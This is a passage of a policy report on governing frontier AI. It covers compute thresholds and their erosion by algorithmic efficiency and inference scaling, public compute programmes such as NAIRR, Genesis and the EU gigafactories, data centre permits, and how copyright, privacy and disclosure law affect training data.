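Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so the drift is already happening. The forum user backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that many of the models used considerably less, and that Anthropic's figure includes training after pretraining. The total therefore cannot be low merely because Anthropic left out reinforcement learning.

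This matters most in California, where the duty to publish a report applies to each new frontier model. A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP falls outside the definition of a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic would still have its company-wide duties if it had trained a model above the threshold, and it publishes detailed reports on its models anyway. The gap would matter more with a developer that preferred to publish nothing. The European threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of these models, though Anthropic has not given the exact figures needed to confirm this.

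It is less clear how far below the threshold the most capable models can go. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guessed that the first version of Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that training has since become about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10^26. Nesov is an outsider, and outsiders have overestimated Claude's compute before. If his guesses are roughly right, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP already misses the models just behind the most capable ones and is close to missing the most capable ones too.

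### Spending compute when the model answers

Training compute also misses what happens after training. Inference is the running of a trained model, and a reasoning model uses more of it by working through a problem at length before it answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, examines what follows if developers put most of their extra compute there. He uses a rule of thumb in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

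effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Studies suggest that ten times as much inference is often worth between 3 and 10 times as much pretraining, or about 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude. At a midpoint of 0.7, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below every general threshold, would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP if given 10,000 times the usual inference (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Even at the low end, it would perform roughly like one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

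Such a multiplier would take too much compute for ordinary use, but not for a few important tasks. Ord gives typical figures for a model at the level of GPT-4: a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens in each answer. By the counting rule in the first section, training takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. One answer that is 10,000 times longer than usual takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth as much.

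Two things limit this route. First, many methods of using extra inference stop helping beyond some point, and getting past that point takes research. Developers were making fast progress on this when Ord wrote, and he thought OpenAI's research assistant of early 2025 might already outperform a system pretrained on 10^26 FLOP. Second, the gains are uneven, and are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Regulators still have reason to worry about cyberattacks, since an attacker can usually check whether an attack has worked.

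Ord objects to adding inference compute to the training total. Present thresholds regulate dangerous objects, he argues, whereas the new total would depend on how somebody uses the model, so the same model would be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. He suggests covering all models above 10^26 FLOP, plus those above a smaller figure such as 10^24 whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. Because leading models now routinely reason at length, that would amount to a threshold of 10^24 for most of the industry.

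Caputo considers requiring cloud companies to report any customer whose inference on a model passes some threshold above the model's training compute, unless the customer has authorisation. But on Ord's figures, a single task using 10,000 times the normal inference would fall far below this threshold, while a popular service would cross it through ordinary traffic, because commercial frontier systems usually use more compute in deployment than in training. Caputo concedes that dangerous uses might not need enough compute to stand out, and that the monitoring would be more intrusive than counting the compute in a training run, since the cloud company would have to learn something about what its customers were doing.

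Heavy inference has some advantages for a government. If a model needs 100 times the inference, its developer's chips can run only a hundredth as many copies when it is ready, so its first effects are smaller. Early systems that match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give officials time to study them. Anyone who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one would also have to pay a lot to run it. But developers can spread inference across many sites much more easily than training, so a government that looks for frontier AI in the largest data centres will miss more of it.

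### Spending inference to train a better model

A developer can also feed the results of inference back into training. In the simplest method, a reasoning model produces many proofs or programs, a computer checks them, and the developer trains the next model on the correct ones. The compute used to train the new model still counts toward a threshold, but whether the compute used to produce the examples also counts depends on how a law defines training.

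A more ambitious version repeats the process many times. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for the board game Go. It started with an untrained network. A search program used the network to look many moves ahead, which made its play much stronger but also slower. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, so that it could play nearly as well without searching. The next round started with this improved network. Within three days the system won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days the network could play at roughly the level of a human professional without any search.

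When Ord wrote, nobody knew whether language models could keep improving in this way for long. The process might stall after a few rounds, or work only in subjects with checkable answers. If it did work, it would produce a capable model that needs no unusual amount of inference compute in use. The model's total training compute might well exceed the European threshold, but Ord reads the Act as requiring oversight only when a company deploys the model. A company could keep improving a model internally without outsiders knowing how capable it had become. Ord therefore recommends that developers disclose their current capabilities and their plans for greater ones. California's law goes a little way toward this by requiring large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally.

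### If pretraining stalls, and if it does not

Caputo wrote in early 2025, when reports suggested that larger pretraining runs were bringing disappointing gains. He argued that existing laws would still work if all AI progress stalled, since few new dangers would arise. He argued that they would also work if developers found a way to keep scaling pretraining, because the largest runs would still produce the best models.

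Caputo thinks the hard case for regulators would be a ceiling on what pretraining alone can achieve. Leading companies would reach it and buy fewer chips for larger runs, so chips would become cheaper and newcomers would catch up. Further progress would then depend on ideas that are harder to predict than the returns to compute. An agency used to following a handful of companies would have to follow many, using different methods. Caputo suggests that it could save effort by monitoring the methods themselves, or by grouping similar models, because there will probably be fewer methods than companies.

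He also considered that scaling could return in another form, with companies spending their compute on inference, synthetic training data or AI systems that do AI research. Large companies would keep their advantage, so a regulator would still know whom to watch, but a threshold based only on pretraining would not count this compute.

Events since then fit none of these cases neatly. OpenAI's measured loss has fallen faster since early 2026 than before, so pretraining did not stall. Spending on compute at the leading companies is still growing three- to fourfold a year, and the frontier has not filled with low-cost newcomers. Yet most Claude models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Caputo expected thresholds to keep working if pretraining resumed, but he was thinking of progress through larger runs. A training compute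 threshold misses improvements that developers get from the same number of FLOP, just as it misses improvements from inference.

### What other triggers would require a regulator to measure

Bommasani and colleagues compare triggers by when the quantity can be known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because a company that decides whether a law applies to it may decide that it does not. They cite an earlier AI law in New York that largely failed for this reason.

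| Trigger | What the regulator must measure | When the figure is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train one model, including later training | Before training | Capability per FLOP keeps rising |
| Research spending | Compute bills and staff pay for frontier research | During the year | Companies must separate research from other work |
| Revenue | Sales in the company's accounts | After each financial year | A dangerous model may earn nothing |
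| Capability | Results on agreed tests | After training | Experts must agree on the tests |
| Users | People or businesses that use the model | After release | Nobody can fully count users of an open-weight model |

Revenue is the easiest of these to audit but has the weakest connection to danger. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size, because small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential models, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. California's heavier duties apply only to companies that have both high revenue and a model above the compute threshold. This spares large companies that are only experimenting, but it also exempts small firms with influential models.

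A trigger based on a model's capabilities comes closest to measuring what safety laws address, much as product law limits lead in toys by testing the toys. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat a test, whereas checking training compute requires access to the data centre or its records. But test results come only after the developer has trained the model and perhaps begun using it. Developers and governments also have to agree on which tests to trust, and the US government's capability threshold is classified. A trigger based on user numbers takes effect later still. It suits harms that grow with use, such as biased hiring decisions, but would miss a model that a company doesn't release.

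A threshold based on research spending answers Sacks's complaint better than the other thresholds do. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research over the past 12 months and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. A startup that pays $14 million for one training run would be exempt, and a leading laboratory could not escape the rule by training more efficiently, because its spending on experiments also counts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would cap the share of compute these developers may use for frontier research and make them wait before using a newly changed model to automate that research.

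Those duties need much finer measurement than the trigger does. An auditor can find a company's total spending in its accounts, but a cap on research compute requires someone to classify every job on every chip as research or something else. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a system in which a company would log each job in a database with its purpose, the model and data it used, and its chip-hours. They admit that the basic method would not work against companies that tried to cheat, but estimate that further checks could hold the error to about 6%. No regulator has yet run such a system, so the estimate is untested.

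### Thresholds as a first filter

After listing these weaknesses, Bommasani and colleagues still conclude that training compute may work best as an easily applied first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look, though it should not be used alone. No alternative can replace it in that role, because regulators have no other measure of a particular model before training starts.

A compute threshold used as a first filter should be low, because a model that falls below it may get no scrutiny at all. The first duty should be light, such as a short notice to the regulator, so that catching too many models does little harm. Heavier duties can then depend on test results or research spending. By this standard, 10^26 FLOP is already too high. The European threshold is better, but the EU attaches a full set of duties to it, so lowering it would impose real costs on smaller companies.

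A threshold used as a filter also needs regular adjustment, which is easier under some laws than others. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a threshold set in a bill that takes a year to pass will be six times too high by the time it passes.

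## What changes when governments build, fund or permit computing capacity?

Compute thresholds place duties on developers that already have chips. Governments can also influence who gets chips, by paying for computing capacity or deciding whether a company may build it. Public compute is capacity that a government owns, funds or allocates for research and public purposes. Officials can steer its use by choosing the users and setting conditions. For example, they can favour a project that no company would fund, or require users to publish their results. Permits give officials less precise control, because a planning office rules on the building rather than the models that will run inside it.

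Davies and Vipra (2025) sort public compute into four kinds in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. A state can build general-purpose supercomputers, build machines specifically for AI, support a network of smaller centres, or help users pay for commercial cloud services. Cloud vouchers need no construction, but the money goes to existing providers and the state owns nothing afterwards. Most programmes across the four kinds mainly serve researchers.

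### The American programmes

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR largely matches researchers with time on university supercomputers and with cloud credits and model access from companies. It served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The NSF is now making it permanent and has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it, which pays for a web portal, training and coordination, not chips. A separate $100 million programme will support ten regional hubs, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

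*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a guide for applicants (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), lists the federally supported machines. Together they have about 1,360 chips of the H100 generation and 900 older A100s, though other researchers share some of them. Applicants must work through an organisation in the United States, finish within 12 months and make their results openly available. They submit a proposal of under three pages, which at least two reviewers judge on feasibility, readiness and need. A committee with a representative from every provider, including the companies, then matches successful applicants to machines.

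The NSF has spent far more on Horizon, a supercomputer in Texas. TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) puts the investment at over $400 million and reports that 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, are already running. AI projects will compete for time on Horizon with simulations of galaxies, earthquakes and viruses.

The Genesis Mission is larger and more directive. President Trump set it up under the Department of Energy in November 2025 to double scientific productivity within a decade using AI. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. Nvidia put the number of proposals at more than 5,000, according to EconoTimes'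 *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026), so roughly one in seventeen succeeded.

Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the $5 billion comes from the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies, so not all of it is new money. It will pay for datasets, research awards and facilities as well as compute. Total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Even if Gil is right, a programme that draws on existing science budgets changes the direction of research more than its total amount.

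### Europe, Britain and India

The EU has two tiers of public AI computing. AI Factories attach AI machines and support staff to public supercomputing centres, where researchers and small companies can apply for computing time. The EU had chosen 19 AI Factories by October 2025. Gigafactories are to be several times larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and private consortia will build and run them. The EU opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories in July 2026. It hopes for over €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

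Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU will support AI gigafactories by buying computing time once they are running, rather than by paying for construction. It promises to buy time worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match this. Public bodies get a guaranteed share of the time, and investors get a guaranteed customer. So far the EU has committed €1 billion, and a further €4 billion depends on a budget it has not yet adopted. Each site needs at least €4–5 billion, so seven would cost €28–35 billion. The EU's firm commitment covers 3–4% of that.

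Britain's AI Research Resource is smaller but already in use. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and opened in 2025 with 5,448 H100-generation Nvidia chips. A second machine, Dawn in Cambridge, has about 1,000 Intel chips. Researchers apply for free computing time through competitive calls. In January 2025 the government set a goal of expanding the resource twentyfold by 2030.

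India mostly subsidises private supply. In 2024 its government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, a little under half of it for compute. By late 2025 private providers had put about 38,000 chips of various types into the scheme. The government pays up to 40% of the bill for approved startups, researchers and public bodies, so they can rent a chip for around a dollar an hour.

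### How the programmes compare with private spending

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists the largest American technology companies' capital spending plans for 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. At the upper end of these plans, the four would spend $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. At that rate, their spending would equal the federal commitment to Genesis in two and a half days, the cost of Horizon in about five hours, and the NAIRR centre's five-year budget in 25 minutes.

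The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap in AI research, because the companies' spending includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and much of their AI capacity serves customers. A more informative measure is how much of a frontier model a public machine could train.

Take a run of 10^26 FLOP as the yardstick, and suppose that a government gave one project a whole machine for 90 days. An H100-class chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the first section, and a Blackwell chip perhaps 10^15. For Horizon the sum is:

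4,000 × 10^15 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

| Machine | Chips | Share of a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's newer chips, combined | 1,360 H100-class | 4% |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 H100-class | 17% |
| Horizon (US) | 4,000 Blackwell | 31% |
| Equinox (US, announced for 2026) | 10,000 Blackwell | 78% |
| Solstice (US, planned) | 100,000 Blackwell | 780% |

Equinox and Solstice are Department of Energy machines that were planned as of October 2025, according to ANS's *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025). A European gigafactory with 100,000 Blackwell chips would match Solstice. If the largest models now take 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as one outsider guessed, every share would be a third as large. NAIRR's share is also hypothetical because its chips are split across five separate systems.

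The public machines now running could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but the planned ones could. At the rental price assumed in the last section, the Genesis commitment would pay for about 35 runs of 10^26 FLOP. A government that wanted its own frontier model would find it harder to recruit the researchers and pay for all the experiments that precede the final run than to pay for the run itself. It would also have to stop dividing its machines among hundreds of projects.

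A programme like NAIRR is meant to divide its chips among many users. The guide by Dahan and colleagues includes a sample request for a course in which 150 students each use a large chip for 20 hours. NAIRR's newer chips could supply those 3,000 chip-hours in a little over two hours. Studying how an existing open-weight model works can also take far less compute than training one. Public compute on this scale can greatly change who is able to study frontier AI, but has little effect on how quickly it advances.

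### Speeding up protection first

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced differential technological development, the idea that society should try to develop protective technologies sooner and dangerous ones later. The order matters because harm is most likely while a danger exists without a remedy.

Suppose AI able to design a dangerous pathogen is four years away and a good detection system is six years away. The world would be exposed for two years. If all research went twice as fast, the danger would arrive in two years and the protection in three. That would halve the exposed period but make it start two years earlier, leaving less time to prepare in other ways. If only detection research went twice as fast, the protection would arrive in three years, a year before the danger.

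Public compute looks well suited to favouring protective projects, since officials can give them chips without having to stop anyone else's work. A serious difficulty is that many of these projects also have other uses. Research on why a model gives wrong answers can make it both safer and more useful, and a model trained to recognise dangerous pathogens may help someone design one. Also, if a public programme pays for safety work that a company would have done anyway, the company can use its own chips for something else.

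NAIRR comes closest to allocating compute in this way. Reviewers score proposals on how well they fit its focus areas, the first of which covers methods that improve AI's security, trust and interpretability (how well people can understand what a model is doing). But that area also includes AI for scientific discovery, and others cover automation and open-source models. The guide reserves no share of the chips for protective work, so a safety project has no advantage over one that makes AI more capable.

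Genesis's national challenges include detecting biological threats early and tracing their source, but also accelerating the design of weapons systems. A state may have good reasons to want both, but funding them together is not differential development. A stricter version would reserve part of each machine for protective projects and have reviewers ask whether a proposal would help defenders more than attackers. The quota would be easy to write into the allocation rules. Judging the proposals would be harder, and the results would depend on who the reviewers are. Kovac reports a proposed federal rule that would let political appointees instead of peer reviewers choose which research proposals get grants.

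### Power, land and permission to build

A private data centre needs land, planning approval and a connection to the electricity grid, and in most places public bodies control at least one of these. Governments have used this control both to restrict data centres and to encourage them. Examples of encouragement include a 2025 American executive order that aimed to speed up federal permits for data centres, and Britain's AI Growth Zones, which offer faster planning and help with grid connections.

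On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium on large new data centres in the United States. It halts those that need more than 50 megawatts for up to a year while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air. Data Center Watch (2026) reports in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* that large users of electricity, including data centres, were seeking more than 12 gigawatts of connections in the state. Fourteen state legislatures have considered restrictions, and Maine's passed a moratorium that the governor vetoed. Towns and counties set most of the limits in force.

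Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the stalled projects at $10 billion. That is a little over 1% of what the four companies plan to spend in a year, and developers can take their projects to another state. The order may well protect New York's grid, but it will hardly slow AI. Slowing AI would require many of the places with spare power to act together.

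The size limit would also do little to slow training. If an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, 50 megawatts can supply roughly 36,000 of them. At the speed assumed above, they would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 weeks. A site just small enough to avoid the moratorium could therefore train a model at the Californian threshold.

Making electricity dearer is a gentler brake than refusing permits. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple*, model a developer that chooses a capability level x, between 0 and 1, after a government has decided how much renewable power to provide:

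energy needed = k × x^(1+α)

Here k is the energy per unit of compute, and α measures how steeply compute needs rise with capability. If α is 1, doubling capability takes four times the energy. If the market value of capability rises at least as fast as the energy required, the developer pushes to the frontier even when it has to burn fossil fuel, and extra clean power may support more AI without replacing the fossil supply. If value rises more slowly, energy costs limit how far the developer goes, and cheap clean power loosens that limit.

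Gui and Dai think that the case where value keeps pace may describe today's frontier. Their model has a single period and a simplified market, so it can't be used to estimate how much a particular tariff would slow anyone. Still, companies planning to spend $740 billion in a year are unlikely to stop because of a higher electricity bill. But a company that is refused a grid connection can't get one at that site by paying more.

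The same reasoning applies to conditional approvals. New York's wider package would require large developers to contribute to grid upgrades and would prompt a review of their tax incentives. This could shift costs from households to AI companies even if every data centre is eventually built.

### Does public compute subsidise the leading companies?

Critics object that public compute strengthens the companies it is meant to counterbalance. Governments buy chips from Nvidia, rent capacity from the big cloud providers and accept donations from the leading AI labs, so public money and users go to the firms that already dominate.

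*Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven companies have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to Genesis. Nvidia pledged $1 billion of this, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Large teams applying for one $293 million round of Genesis funding needed a private partner, and companies outnumbered universities and national laboratories among the first 278 awards. Credits cost the donor less than their face value if it counts them at retail prices, and a researcher who builds a project around one company's tools may keep using them after the credits run out.

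Suppliers can also withdraw donated computing capacity, so a programme cannot rely on it to steer AI. NAIRR's January 2026 guide lists the contributions from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud service as paused.

Europe's tender for AI gigafactories builds in dependence on global cloud companies by letting them act as major early customers and run their share of the capacity outside its sovereignty rules. Open Future points out that the project is supposed to reduce these same firms' dominance. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips will be American too.

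The objection is weak as a claim about revenue, though. Horizon's entire cost is about 0.05% of what the four companies plan to spend this year, and losing such orders would not hurt Nvidia. The stronger worry is about which software a generation of researchers learns and whose permission they need to continue their work.

Davies and Vipra propose five remedies, and existing programmes already apply some of them in part:

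- **Keep industry lobbying out of compute strategy.** NAIRR lets applicants who want only government machines hide their proposals from the corporate partners. But the companies still sit on the committee that matches projects to machines.
- **Make purchases part of a wider industrial strategy.** NAIRR includes accelerators from Cerebras, Groq and other rivals of Nvidia, which gives researchers some experience of the alternatives. Buying them in quantity would do more for those firms.
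- **Attach conditions to access.** NAIRR's rule on open results prevents a user from keeping publicly funded findings private.
- **Provide other resources alongside compute.** Small organisations often lack data and engineers as well as chips, and NAIRR's new centre will offer training and link its machines to public datasets.
- **Act on market concentration directly.** Competition law could do this, but an agency that hands out computing time has no such power.

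The last remedy matters most for Europe. Under the gigafactory tender, bidders that depend on a few large customers must present a plan, with deadlines, for finding others. But if European demand does not grow, an operator with loans to repay will have a strong incentive to keep renting to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The EU could reduce that risk by buying a larger share of the computing time itself, but only if its next budget provides the money.

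## Can governments steer AI through the data it is trained on?

A research team with free computing time still needs data to train a model. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes, and copyright and privacy laws determine who may copy it. Governments also hold large amounts of data, such as hospital and tax records. They can therefore try to steer AI by restricting the data developers collect or by choosing which government data to give them.

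### Why text is harder to withhold than chips

Unlike chips, text can be withheld only until someone copies it, and copying costs almost nothing. Laboratories have collected web pages for years, and Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, gives its copies to anyone. A new rule can protect text that nobody has collected yet, but it does much less about existing collections, which stay useful because much of what they contain, such as grammar and chemistry, changes slowly.

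It is also hard to tell what data a model was trained on, because the model stores parameters, not documents. The usual test, called membership inference, relies on a model predicting text slightly better if it was trained on it. An outsider compares the model's error on a suspect text with its error on similar text that cannot have been in the training data. The difference is tiny when a document appeared only once among trillions of tokens. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tried several such tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and most did barely better than guessing.

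This affects what owners can prove. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot in the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's highest court. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the court that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. American owners have an advantage because US courts can make a defendant hand over its internal records.

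### Copyright

Training normally involves copying works into a dataset, reformatting and processing them (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Copyright gives owners control over copying, so the legal question is whether an exception covers copying for training. The leading jurisdictions have given different answers.

In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a defence that depends largely on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Two federal judges in California ruled for developers in June 2025. William Alsup held that Anthropic made fair use of books when it trained Claude on them, but not when it kept over 7 million pirated books in a permanent library. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it offered too little evidence that its models would hurt their sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*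 points out that both decisions depend on the facts of their cases. The US Copyright Office also thinks that some training is fair use and some is not.

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence had used thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database, to train a rival search engine. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which a company copied material for a highly similar purpose, to compete with its owner. Ross's system only returned passages from existing court opinions and was not generative. But lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in the generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach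 Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

Much depends on what counts as harm to the market. In the Ross case, the lower court held that an effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough (Ballard Spahr, 2025). If other courts agree, almost any unlicensed training would count as harm, because the owner could have charged for it. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count those lost fees. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026), US courts had still not settled the matter in early November, with dozens of lawsuits pending.

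Under a copyright exception in a 2019 EU directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner has opted out. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Szpunar's provisional view is that the exception covers training and does not unreasonably prejudice owners. The court need not follow him, and Mondaq's *First Ever CJEU Case on Generative AI and Copyright* (2025) gave 2027 as the earliest likely date for its judgment. According to Revera's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, most online content carries no opt-out in the required format, so in practice the rule favours developers. But Szpunar treats it as a separate use when a chatbot fetches an article to answer a question, and press publishers may be able to prohibit that.

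Britain is stricter and requires a licence to copy copyrighted works for commercial training. Its government proposed a copyright exception with an opt-out for rights holders, but most respondents to its consultation rejected the idea, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. In March 2026 the government declined to back any reform, which left the licence requirement in place (Simmons & Simmons, *A masterclass in can-kicking*, 2026). Developers can easily avoid the rule by training elsewhere, though, because it applies only to copying in Britain. The picture agency Getty Images had to drop its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator in 2025 because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain.

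Japan is the most permissive of the four. Since 2019 its law has allowed copying for data analysis, including by companies, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the owner. Owners have no general right to opt out.

A developer can therefore train where the law is lenient and sell the model elsewhere. The EU's AI Act tries to prevent this by requiring anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting European opt-outs, wherever the training took place.

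In the scaling law from the first section, the data term is B / D^β, where D is the number of training tokens. If β is about 0.3 and owners withdrew a tenth of the tokens, that term would rise by only 3%. They would have to withdraw nine-tenths to double it. But the formula treats all tokens as equal, so it does not account for the loss of well-edited news and reference material. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that websites had closed off about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset, but 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Opt-outs are thus more likely to change what models know than how fast they improve.

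### What licences add to a frontier budget

The best-known price for training text comes from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over the pirated books, which received a judge's final approval in July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to AP (2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of a US copyright case, though damages at trial could have reached hundreds of billions. The amounts of some other settlements are private. In October 2025, for example, Universal Music ended its suit against the song generator Udio in return for a payment and a licensing agreement.

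The $3,000 is a price for piracy more than for training, since Alsup also held that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. The table compares three prices for the same 482,000 books with Anthropic's spending on compute, which Josh You estimates at an annual rate of about $40 billion in late 2026.

| Basis | Price per book | Total | Share of a year's compute spending |
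|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and scanning | $20 (assumed) | $10 million, once | 0.02% |
| Licence at a rate HarperCollins negotiated in 2024 | $5,000 for three years | $0.8 billion a year | 2% |
| Settlement | $3,000 | $1.5 billion, once | 4% |

Licensing news and social media would cost extra. Press reports put OpenAI's agreement with News Corp at up to $250 million over five years, and Google's with Reddit at about $60 million a year. Twenty deals of that size would cost about $1.1 billion a year. With the book licences, the total would be $1.9 billion, a little under 5% of the compute budget. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, so it increases by that percentage in roughly two weeks.

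For a startup, the same bill would be over 130 times the $14 million cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run. Licensing at these prices would hardly slow the leading companies, but it would pay authors and publishers and protect companies that can afford it from competitors that can't.

Requiring developers to license all their training data would be far more disruptive. If a book has 130,000 tokens, the settlement comes to about 2.4 cents a token, and 15 trillion tokens at that price would cost $360 billion. Nobody would charge that much for ordinary web pages, but finding and paying their millions of owners would take so much work that developers would leave out most of the pages.

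### Privacy law

Web text contains a lot of personal information, and EU law requires a legal ground for using it. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks, then restored it with an age check and a form for objecting to training. Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts in June 2024 after the Irish regulator intervened, but went ahead in May 2025 after a court in Cologne refused to stop it. By then, European regulators had agreed that a developer may rely on its "legitimate interest" in training if that interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned.

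Privacy law has delayed some uses of data in Europe by months and given people a way to object. Its strongest remedy is an order to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the photos it had misused and the face recognition models it had built from them. Such an order gets around the problem of old copies by removing what the developer gained from them. But it is easier to impose on a small company's narrow model than on a frontier model, where the offending data might be a millionth of the total and millions of people might use the product.

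### Disclosure rules, and China's rules on content

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. In the Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by volume. They also provide information about licensed, user and synthetic data. They report quantities in very broad bands, and the middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

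California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to provide a high-level description of the datasets used to train them. Among other things, developers must state whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed any of the data.

Both laws work by helping other people to act, and neither takes data away from a developer. A publisher that finds its domain on a European list no longer has to rely on membership inference to show that a developer used its site. But the list doesn't identify individual pages, and a small publisher may well fall outside the top tenth.

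China regulates the content of training data. Its 2023 rules for public generative AI services require lawful sources and consent for personal information. A technical standard also requires developers to sample each source before collecting from it, and to reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. After collection, staff must check at least 4,000 random items by hand, and 96% must pass. Harmful material includes the promotion of terrorism and content that undermines "socialist core values".

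China's rules on training data are the most direct attempt by any large state to decide what models learn. Their effect is hard to isolate because the standard that contains them also requires developers to test whether their finished models refuse forbidden questions. Nothing suggests that the rules have slowed China's laboratories nearly as much as the chip shortage has.

### Data that governments can supply

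A government can also publish data that it wants models to learn from. The French company Pleias, with support from France's culture ministry, has released Common Corpus, a collection of about 2 trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. That is around an eighth of the 15 trillion tokens in the first section's example, so it could train a useful model but not replace the web. Public collections matter more for small languages. Researchers working with the National Library of Norway trained models with and without copyrighted Norwegian books and newspapers. The books and the newspapers both improved the models' Norwegian, although fiction may have made the models slightly worse.

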